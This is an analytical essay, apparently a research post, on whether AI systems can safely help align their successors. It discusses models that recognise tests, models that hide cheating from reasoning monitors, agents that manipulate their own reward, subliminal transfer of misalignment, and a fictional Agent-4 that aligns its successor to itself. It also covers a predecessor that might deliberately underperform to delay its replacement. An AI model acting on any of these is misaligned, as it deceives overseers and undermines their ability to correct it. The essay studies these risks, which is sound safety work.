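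Still, the comparison supports choosing a new check partly by how little its misses overlap with those of the existing one. Suppose a company has a check that misses 10% of bad systems. If it adds a second check that misses only 5%, but the first check misses all of those too, the two together still miss 5%. If it instead adds a check that misses 30%, independently of the first, the two together miss 3%.

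### What would justify taking the step?

Engineers in other dangerous industries put this kind of reasoning into a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, so a lack of bad test results isn't enough.

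OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to training. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In late September it published guidelines for what such evidence and precautions should include.

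The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning only, not the use of the finished model. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and have agents and people check the training data. They should also attack their sandboxes with partly trained versions of the new model, keep records that nobody can alter, and set up alerts that pause a run automatically. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

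By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

One reason for this caution is that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that none of OpenAI's existing tests captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that these new failures appeared during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model before restoring limited access. It could correct the model through experience because it could tolerate the failures happening first. Bowkis and colleagues fear that this ordinary kind of correction will be unavailable for more dangerous systems.

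Tests are also less informative when a model can recognise them. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training may have made the model more careful in situations that look like tests. Suppose a system never misbehaves in tests it recognises but misbehaves in 5% of all other situations. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1%. If its successor misbehaves in 8% of other situations but recognises 95% of tests, testers will measure 0.4% and conclude that the step worked.

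To address this, OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise tests, and to set levels at which training can't proceed. One way to track this is to read a model's reasoning, which may also reveal other problems. OpenAI calls a model monitorable to the extent that monitors can reliably detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions. The guidelines say that automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning during training. Carlsmith cites an experiment that shows why. A model trained against bad intentions in its reasoning kept cheating but hid it. Even so, this source of evidence may be getting weaker, because in some tests OpenAI's newest model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

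Nobody has settled what a sufficient case for a step would contain. In the earlier example, where a company trains systems A, B, C and D, the arguments about checking suggest that a case for putting C to work needs at least the following:

- **A limited claim.** The company says what C will do, for how long and with access to what. "C is aligned" is too vague for anyone to test.
- **Fresh tests.** Nobody used these tests to choose C's training method, and the company reports how often C recognised them.
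- **A measured rate of detection.** The engineers plant flaws in the work under review and count how many the reviewers find.
- **Evidence that fails in different ways.** The case includes results from several methods and names the assumptions they share.
- **A plan for being wrong.** The company sets in advance which results would make it stop, and shows that it could contain C if the claim were false.

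Engineers can use the share of planted flaws that reviewers find to roughly estimate how many real ones they missed. Suppose the engineers plant 50 flaws, and reviewers find 40 of them along with 12 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 12 are 80% of the real total, so there were 15 and three remain. But training has already removed many of the flaws that reviewers notice easily. Those that survived training are probably harder to find than any the engineers thought to plant, so three is more likely too low than too high.

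Bowkis and colleagues point out that if C will also help to align D, the company's case must also include an estimate of whether people will be able to assess C's research well enough to reach a calibrated judgment about D. C might pass every test of its own behaviour and still produce research that nobody can evaluate. The company could then use C for other work, but it would have no good grounds for letting C help to align D.

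## What if a system in the sequence has aims of its own?

Planted flaws and repeated experiments can expose an honest mistake, partly because the system that made it has no reason to hide it. A system that pursues a goal its developers did not choose may have a reason to hide flaws in its work.

A sequence is especially exposed to a system with aims of its own because each system helps shape the next. If B has such aims, it can rate C's work, or recommend a method for training C, in whatever way serves them. C then has the same influence over D. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of introducing unwanted aims. If no system passed its aims on, the tenth system would have a 2% chance of having any. If every system passes them on, the tenth system's chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Anthropic has found that some trained models undermine safety work in simulated projects.

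### When an agent helps to set its own reward

In the one-agent version of Christiano's scheme, people compute the agent's reward with the agent's help. Christiano warned in 2017 that this arrangement has "unattractive equilibria", in which the agent manipulates its reward and the manipulated reward reinforces the manipulation.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Arthur can hand in honest work, which Hugh always rates 7, or misleading work that looks better than it is. Hugh rates misleading work 3 if the copy of Arthur that advises him points out the problem, and 9 if that copy praises the work. If a share m of the advice is misleading, misleading work earns on average

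3 × (1 − m) + 9 × m = 3 + 6m

This is more than 7 when m is above two-thirds. Training removes the habit of misleading Hugh when m is below that level and strengthens it when m is above. A stronger habit makes the advice worse, which raises the ratings for misleading work even further. Eventually all of Arthur's work is misleading, and Hugh sees only that ratings have risen from 7 to 9. Nobody gave Arthur this aim, and Arthur could have started without it.

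Two-thirds is a lot of bad advice, but the threshold is lower for harder tasks. If a task is so hard that Hugh rates honest work only 4, misleading work becomes the better strategy once a sixth of the advice is bad.

The first of Christiano's two remedies is for Hugh to judge some of the work without Arthur. In the original example, if Hugh judges alone more than a third of the time and gives misleading work a 3 when he does, misleading work can never earn more than honest work. But Hugh consults Arthur because he can't judge all of the work alone. If he would rate the misleading work 8 without help, judging alone only encourages it.

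The other remedy is for Hugh to consult an older version of Arthur. The current Arthur then can't raise its reward by giving worse advice, because it isn't the adviser. It will be the adviser later, though, so people have to notice the manipulation before then. Developers sometimes use older versions in the same way to stabilise programs that learn by playing against themselves.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

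A model can also pass on a trait without manipulating anything. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their experiment, which van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated with freely available models, goes as follows:

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls.
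2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes any answer that refers to the trait. For the number task, it keeps only correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student trains on the remaining answers. It starts as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but never sees the instruction about owls.
5. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait, and the researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

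The student often names the teacher's favourite. Cloud and colleagues also found that students of misaligned teachers became misaligned after training on filtered numbers, code or written reasoning.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals and extended it to politicians. A control student based on the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student whose teacher preferred Trump named him in about 78%. Reading the training data would not have revealed the teacher's preference. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers written by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. But the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect. Some Qwen students named their teacher's animal less often than the control did.

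Training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls because the same internal weights affect many of a model's outputs. For example, a simple model might have two weights, both initially 0. Its fondness for owls equals the first weight, and the number it writes is the sum of the two. Training one copy, the teacher, to love owls raises its first weight to 1, so it writes 1 instead of 0. Another copy, the student, starts with both weights at 0. Learning to write 1 will normally raise them equally, to 0.5 each. The student is then half as fond of owls as the teacher, although it was trained only on a number. In a model built differently, the number might depend on weights that have nothing to do with owls.

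Cloud and colleagues make a similar theoretical argument for a single training step, when teacher and student start from the same weights. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends it to longer training, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models that started out different, and concluded that teacher and student need a shared base model. If so, the danger is greatest when a successor is a further-trained copy of its predecessor, and much smaller when people pretrain it from scratch.

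Later experiments mostly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a Qwen student named dogs 10.1% of the time before training and 5.2% after training on numbers from a teacher of another family, OLMo, that preferred dogs. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. Among small models that shared everything with their teacher, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

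Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on how people train the student. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually when the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training speed for each size of add-on and found that the effect also depends on the amount of data. With about 26,000 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named cats 87% of the time when they trained the smallest add-on and 3% of the time when they trained all the weights. More examples strengthened the effect, and with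 orders of magnitude more, it also appeared when they trained all the weights. Developers may well have that much data from a predecessor, so training all the weights may not prevent transfer.

### From favourite animals to misalignment

A preference for a particular animal is very different from an aim that could do harm. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a teacher model instructed to have a bias passed on even simple preferences in only one of four models, and failed to pass on the view that AI is superior to humans.

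But misalignment can also transfer, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found. They trained teachers on harmful answers about medicine or sport, until the teachers gave coherent but misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions. The original model did so for 6.7%. Students that began as copies of the original then learned from these teachers in three ways, using either harmless prompts on many topics or mathematics problems. The table gives the share of misaligned answers afterwards:

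| What the student learned from | Many topics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| The teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The middle row matters most for bootstrapping because it resembles the judging form of a step. The teacher only scored the words the student had chosen and wrote nothing for the student to copy. In a similar experiment, Askin and colleagues removed the student's misaligned answers before they could affect training, and the student became just as misaligned.

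Scoring passed on about 79% of the teacher's added misalignment when it covered many topics, and about 23% when it covered mathematics. If later steps passed on the same shares, about half of the added misalignment would remain after three steps with many topics, and about 1% with mathematics. A trait that spreads only by accident should therefore fade along the sequence unless something renews it. However, Askin and colleagues ran only one step, and any ordinary test would have exposed teachers this misaligned.

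A subtler aim might transfer more or less strongly, and testing the teacher won't necessarily show which. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that mentioned it. When the mention came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased but passed on much less of the bias.

### A successor aligned to its predecessor

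A system's aim will not fade if the system works to preserve it. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes such a system. In it, a company called OpenBrain trains a series of agents to follow a written specification. The fourth, Agent-4, does much of the company's research but has aims that differ from the specification. When OpenBrain has Agent-4 design Agent-5, Agent-4 plans to align its successor to itself.

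The company discovers this, and the story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain carries on and gets an Agent-5 that serves Agent-4. In the other, it shuts Agent-4 down, returns to older models and builds a new series from there. *AI 202X*, a later LessWrong post, quotes the part of this second ending in which the oversight committee and a model called Safer-3 explore how to rewrite the specification. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that the happier ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment.

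In the story, Agent-4 does not need to seize anything, because people gave it the job of designing its successor. But a story can't show that real systems would behave this way. One reader pointed out that Agent-3, which is also very capable, never develops a plan like Agent-4's, and suggested that how consistently a system pursues its goals matters more than how capable it is.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which a model must choose between aligning its successor to the official specification, at the cost of its own preferences, and aligning the successor to the model's own values while making it look compliant. The test is easy to run, but a model that would choose the second option in practice has a strong reason to choose the first on a test.

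### The misaligned system's own alignment problem

Agent-4 also needs a reliable way to align a more capable system, which people in the story lack. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023) that this need changes what such a system would want, because improved AI systems threaten the originals in the same way that smarter-than-human AI threatens people. If B can't make sure that C will share its aims, building C may be as dangerous for B as for everyone else.

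Salib argues that B faces the same risk if it improves itself instead of building a separate system. If B's goals change during the improvement, the new B will want to keep the new ones. B could stop just before that point only if it could predict the change, which Salib doubts it could do without understanding its own workings very well.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Salib considers two exceptions. Some systems may be able to improve AI without recognising the danger, and others may have solved alignment and have nothing to fear. The order in which abilities arrive therefore matters a lot, because a system that sees the risk and can build successors, but can't yet align them, should hesitate.

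Critics of the argument think B's problem may be easier than ours. People want many things that are hard to write down, whereas a system with a simple goal might much more easily check that its successor shares that goal. Some improvements, such as running faster or on more processors, pose little risk to its goals. A selection effect is also possible, because systems that don't care about preserving their aims will be the first to build successors.

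The most practical objection is that B's developers may have it work on C whether it wants to or not, and can train C without it if it refuses. B then has to compare a C that it helped to shape with one that it didn't, and even a 10% chance of passing on its aims may be better than none. Salib's argument is therefore strongest if B can delay C.

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen expects Agent-4 to try to delay its replacement. Gatlen thinks Agent-4 may be reluctant to create Agent-5 without strong guarantees, and may deliberately underperform to put it off.

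If Salib is right, a sequence that includes a misaligned system is more likely to stall than to get out of control. Developers might notice that B is oddly worse at work on C than at similar work, but they could easily mistake this for a lack of ability. An aligned system that saw the same danger would also hesitate, but it would tell the developers why.

B would also have a reason to do good alignment research, because a method that can reliably give C any chosen goal is as useful to B as to its developers. B and its developers would disagree only about which goal to choose. But B might not want to share the method, because people could use it to correct B.

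B's fear of C does not protect people from B if B is already dangerous without a successor. One commenter who agrees with Salib expects AI to be able to take over the world before it can build a more powerful system that shares its values.

### What developers can do, and what it costs

Older versions can also serve as judges outside the one-agent scheme. If C's unwanted aims first appeared in C, A has no reason to promote them and can help judge D. But A is three generations behind D, so it needs more time and help, and will still miss more. An older judge is more likely to predate the problem, but it is also weaker. If the aims began with A, using A as a judge doesn't help.

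Developers could instead keep two separately pretrained lineages of models and have each check the other's research. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this would greatly reduce accidental transfer through data. It may help less when one model scores another's text. In their experiments on scoring, models from the same lineage were not consistently better at passing on a preference, though much of the preference seemed to pass through the probabilities for animal names.

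Using two separate lineages requires a second pretraining run or reliance on another company's model. The separation is also hard to maintain because, as Feng and colleagues point out, models now write and filter training data for other models and judge the results. The two lineages might also agree on a future that suits them both, and even without colluding they can share blind spots.

People can also keep certain decisions for themselves at every step, such as what C should aim for, which method to use and whether to train C at all. This directly limits B's opportunity to substitute its own goal, but it takes time and works only as well as people understand what they approve. An engineer who approves a training method because B's report makes it look best has not really made the decision. Human approval also wouldn't stop a preference that is passed on through lists of numbers, because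 nobody can see it there.

If these precautions fail, developers may still be able to repair the successor. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, which reduced their misalignment to nearly the original level in all three kinds of training. This worked even when the training data contained misaligned answers, as long as an aligned teacher scored them. To use this method in a sequence, developers need a teacher they have good reason to trust, which probably means an older and weaker one. In these experiments, teacher and student started from the same model, so it is unclear whether a weaker teacher could do the same without making its student less capable.

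## Will developers have time to take each step with care?

Using older models as judges, keeping model lineages separate and having a trusted teacher make repairs all take time, and a company in a hurry can skip any of them. A bootstrapping sequence works only if people finish and check each step before anyone trains the successor or deploys it widely. No alignment method can guarantee this, because it depends on how quickly successors arrive and whether the company building them can wait.

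### How fast alignment research has to go

AI systems that speed up alignment research also speed up the development of their successors, because alignment and capabilities research need nearly the same skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time on a benchmark for reproducing research results in 2024, and had practically mastered it fifteen months later. An agent with this skill can repeat both alignment experiments and techniques for training larger models.

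It may seem enough for both kinds of research to speed up equally. But AI hardly changes the speed of some parts of a careful step. People have to read, argue and decide, and a fault that appears only after a month of use takes a month to find. A company finishes a step in time if

(alignment research ÷ its speed-up) + checks ≤ (time to build the successor ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose that without AI help the successor takes 12 months to build, the alignment research for it takes 6 months, and the checks take 3. These numbers are invented. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the building and the alignment research equally but the checks still take 3 months.

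| Speed-up | Successor ready after | Research and checks take | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 + 3 = 9 months | 3 months to spare |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 + 3 = 6 months | Just in time |
| 3 times | 4 months | 2 + 3 = 5 months | 1 month late |
| 4 times | 3 months | 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months | 1.5 months late |

When capability research is three times as fast, the checks leave only one month for alignment research, which would have to go six times as fast as before. At four times, the checks use up all the time, so no speed-up of alignment research is enough. No single ratio between the two speed-ups is therefore safe, and alignment research has to speed up more than capability research, by a growing margin, unless people also check the successor faster or hold it back.

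OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, fears in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. He also notes that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. That favours capability research, because benchmark performance is much easier to measure than whether a system is trying to do what people want.

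The checks may be getting harder as well. OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models generalise has been to read the reasoning they write out before they act, but Pachocki reports that its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". He says this is partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers often have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hopes that monitors with access to a model's internal activity will help, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress. This limit would apply only to companies that wait until they have that confidence.

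Faster research also lets a mistake spread further before anyone corrects it. Transformer gives the example of a 2006 paper that helped establish the theory that a particular protein causes Alzheimer's disease. The paper contained clear evidence of fraud, yet the theory guided the field for nearly 20 years. The speed of experiments limits how quickly biologists can go wrong, but automated AI research might go as far off course in months.

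### A company that is able to stop

*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a 2023 LessWrong post by someone who helps run the site, describes what a developer would need in order to wait. It points out that bootstrapping plans assume, usually without saying so, an organisation that applies its alignment techniques at every step and pauses when the next system would be too dangerous. Most of the debate is about whether the techniques can work, but the post assumes they can and asks what the organisation has to be like.

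Before each increase in power, the people in charge have to ask concretely whether the next generation is safe to run, including whether it might copy itself onto the internet and gather resources, or collude with other systems. They and everyone else with power in the company, including engineers whose knowledge would be valuable to a competitor, need to be really willing to stop indefinitely if they don't get a satisfying answer. The author thinks each of them has to treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs, and that a company without this attitude is in effect planning to cause a catastrophe.

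Most companies have habits that work against taking each step with care. Employees who don't believe in the danger will find ways around the rules, sometimes with good reason, because many security procedures are only for show. The signs that it is time to stop are subtle, and people are slow to notice anything that would force them to abandon a major plan.

A pause also leaves many employees with nothing to do. They may go on making the system more capable if managers let them choose their own work, but managers who have to find them other work have less time to think about the dangerous system. If there is no plan for these employees, they worry about their jobs and pressure the managers, who then avoid the subject. The author has seen managers put off decisions they knew were right because the conversations felt awkward. Employees who disagree with the pause can also leave and do the same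 work somewhere less careful.

A developer that pauses to take care therefore also needs to keep its methods secret. The pause gains little time if departing staff take the methods for building the successor with them, or if someone steals those methods. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on highly restricted computing clusters, and that it plans to move more research there to protect its algorithms.

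But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to confirm that a company is being careful. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but withheld some of that access, partly to keep their intellectual property secret.

Some organisations do manage to be this careful. Nuclear power stations, airports and aircraft carriers very rarely have serious accidents. The LessWrong post finds few other examples and suggests that changing an existing organisation is slow. A group of hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious accidents after eight years of changes to its management and culture. The author doesn't know how the hospitals measured this and isn't sure whether to believe it. Even if the fall was real, the example is discouraging,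 because hospitals get much clearer feedback on their mistakes than AI developers do.

Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses may be a closer comparison. A former worker told the author that staff generally made as little effort on safety as they could get away with, while managers argued for putting the laboratory in the lowest safety category. One reader replied by describing a laboratory where staff in protective suits studied COVID. They had trained for about a month and passed an exam, but they put off changing the filters and batteries in their suits, and some worked through the night to finish experiments. The reader thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened. Developers following a bootstrapping protocol could easily make the same mistake, since each step that goes well makes the next check look less necessary.

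Other replies to the post were more hopeful. One reader thought developers of computer chips and self-driving cars were a better model than power stations, because they build something new in stages and can lose billions if they miss a bug. Their testing team is often larger than their design team, and they reward it for finding as many important bugs as possible. A self-driving car may start in a few areas, in good weather, and go further only as the evidence improves. These companies already work much as a bootstrapping protocol requires. But they can usually tell when a car has crashed or a chip has failed, and the failure costs them a lot of money. A flaw in alignment may stay hidden, and most of the harm could fall on people outside the company.

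Another reader proposed the "stop work authority" used in some industries, under which any employee may halt work that seems unsafe. The author called this a dream, still several steps away. A third argued that only outside pressure creates such habits, and predicted that most companies with good risk management would turn out to have it because of government regulations. The author doubted that even the best regulations real bureaucracies could carry out would be enough on their own. The author wanted companies to make organisational safety one of their top three priorities, and the gloomiest objection was that this didn't go far enough, because a company may have only one real priority. If that is something else, safety will lose to it too often, and if it is safety, the company may never become established.

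### The pauses of 2026

Three years later, the two leading developers have shown they can pause, at least briefly. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (2026), and it held back its largest planned training run while it added new guardrails. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. By November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

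Anthropic also paused some training in the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to other safety tasks. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. This arrangement gives people something to do during a pause and a reason to finish the safety work.

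But Axios also points out that neither company is stopping. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He added that companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents. A pause after an accident gives developers more time for only one step, while a bootstrapping protocol needs time before every step, including those where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

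Anthropic's announcement on 30 November came closer to this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people need to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports, and it assesses whether major new algorithms are safe and easy to monitor before it uses them in training. The announcement came eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, when investors might have preferred more speed. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which is useful work but suggests that the company was far from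 ready.

The other new measure is a waiting period. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law initially require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This could help a bootstrapping protocol more than an ordinary delay of the same length, because alignment researchers might use the new model while capability researchers wait. However, they would first have to trust the model, and an evaluator would have to distinguish alignment experiments from capability experiments, which often look alike.

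In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much time these measures would gain. In his group's model, waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic keeps to its 14 days throughout, the delays are about two and four weeks, respectively. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. Even if they are several times too low, Anthropic's own commitments would cause delays of weeks or months, much less than Amodei has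 asked for.

### What insiders say about being ready

Amodei first made his case in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought they had no good answer for what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to show the problems that mattered, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and what goes wrong when they don't. If slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and they used it for alignment, he believes it could greatly reduce the risk.

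He gave two reasons for writing then. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

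Pachocki had published his essay six days earlier. He believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" for developers to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He objects to the speed but has not given up on the plan, although he is sometimes quoted as if he had. In the same essay he names an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, as part of OpenAI's most urgent goal. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

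Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment work, was blunter. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, had warned when he resigned that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) reports that Hubinger reposted the warning and agreed that AI could kill everyone, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was "not clearly on track to".

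A supporter of bootstrapping might reply that nobody needs such a plan yet, because the protocol is meant to let later systems find it. Hubinger evidently doesn't think that leaving the question to later systems counts as having a plan. He also said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. If he is right, the company may need the plan before later systems have had time to find it.

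Leike is more hopeful. Before the summer's incidents, Transformer reported his view that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". He and Hubinger, who work at the same company, disagree less than these remarks suggest. Leike is describing how developers can keep up with the next model, while Hubinger is describing where development will lead many models from now, and both say that the hard test will come with systems smarter than people. But keeping up takes time at every step, and Leike's confidence is no reason to expect that companies will take that time.

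### Go on, slow down or stop

The argument for continuing is that developers can learn from failure. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left AI safety research because he thought current methods would be enough, told Transformer that developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage, because training is expensive, models improve fairly slowly while they train, and progress has been smooth. This is a good argument as long as failures are limited and visible, but it doesn't cover a fault that people miss for several steps. It was also stronger before AI began to speed up its own development.

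Pachocki finds a different argument for speed stronger, which is that other people will build dangerous AI and the world will need powerful, aligned systems to defend against it, especially against attacks on computers. But he warns developers not to use this as an excuse for recklessness. He would prefer to steer more of the automated research towards alignment and monitoring while coordinating to slow down.

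Amodei wants to slow down too but calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes people can build AI safely, or of how Anthropic would notice if that belief was wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country joined, since the worry about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

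Lifland thinks that a year or two is far too short. He expects people to need many years, even with AI help, to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025) goes further and rejects relying on bootstrapping at all, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

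China matters to the more modest proposals too. According to Mathur, Amodei says American models are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A delay of one or two years would use up that lead unless China slowed down as well, whether by agreement or because it couldn't get enough advanced chips. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

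Developers could stop building more capable systems and keep using the ones they have for alignment research, in effect giving one step as long as it needs. Amodei's claim that current models still have a great deal to teach supports this, though he doesn't draw that conclusion. In his essay, Pachocki gives the best reason to think this approach would eventually stop working. He says that practical advances in alignment have usually been closely tied to advances in AI generally, and that people are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, research with today's models will at some point stop making progress, but neither claim supports moving on before then.

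People who want to slow down also have to decide when to resume. A bootstrapping protocol requires evidence that the last step worked before anyone builds the successor. Amodei proposes rules of this kind, which would let a government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports giving governments that power, but he expects every such decision to involve disputed judgments because the science of assessing these risks is immature. He sees more promise in limiting how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could probably verify such a limit more easily, but compliance wouldn't show whether a step had worked.

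The choice of rule matters most when the evidence is unclear. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expects this to be the usual result of using weaker AI to align smarter AI. Developers would then have to gamble on the new system or block it. Under a fixed waiting period, they may go ahead when the time is up, even if they still have doubts, whereas a condition makes them wait until those who want to go ahead produce better evidence.
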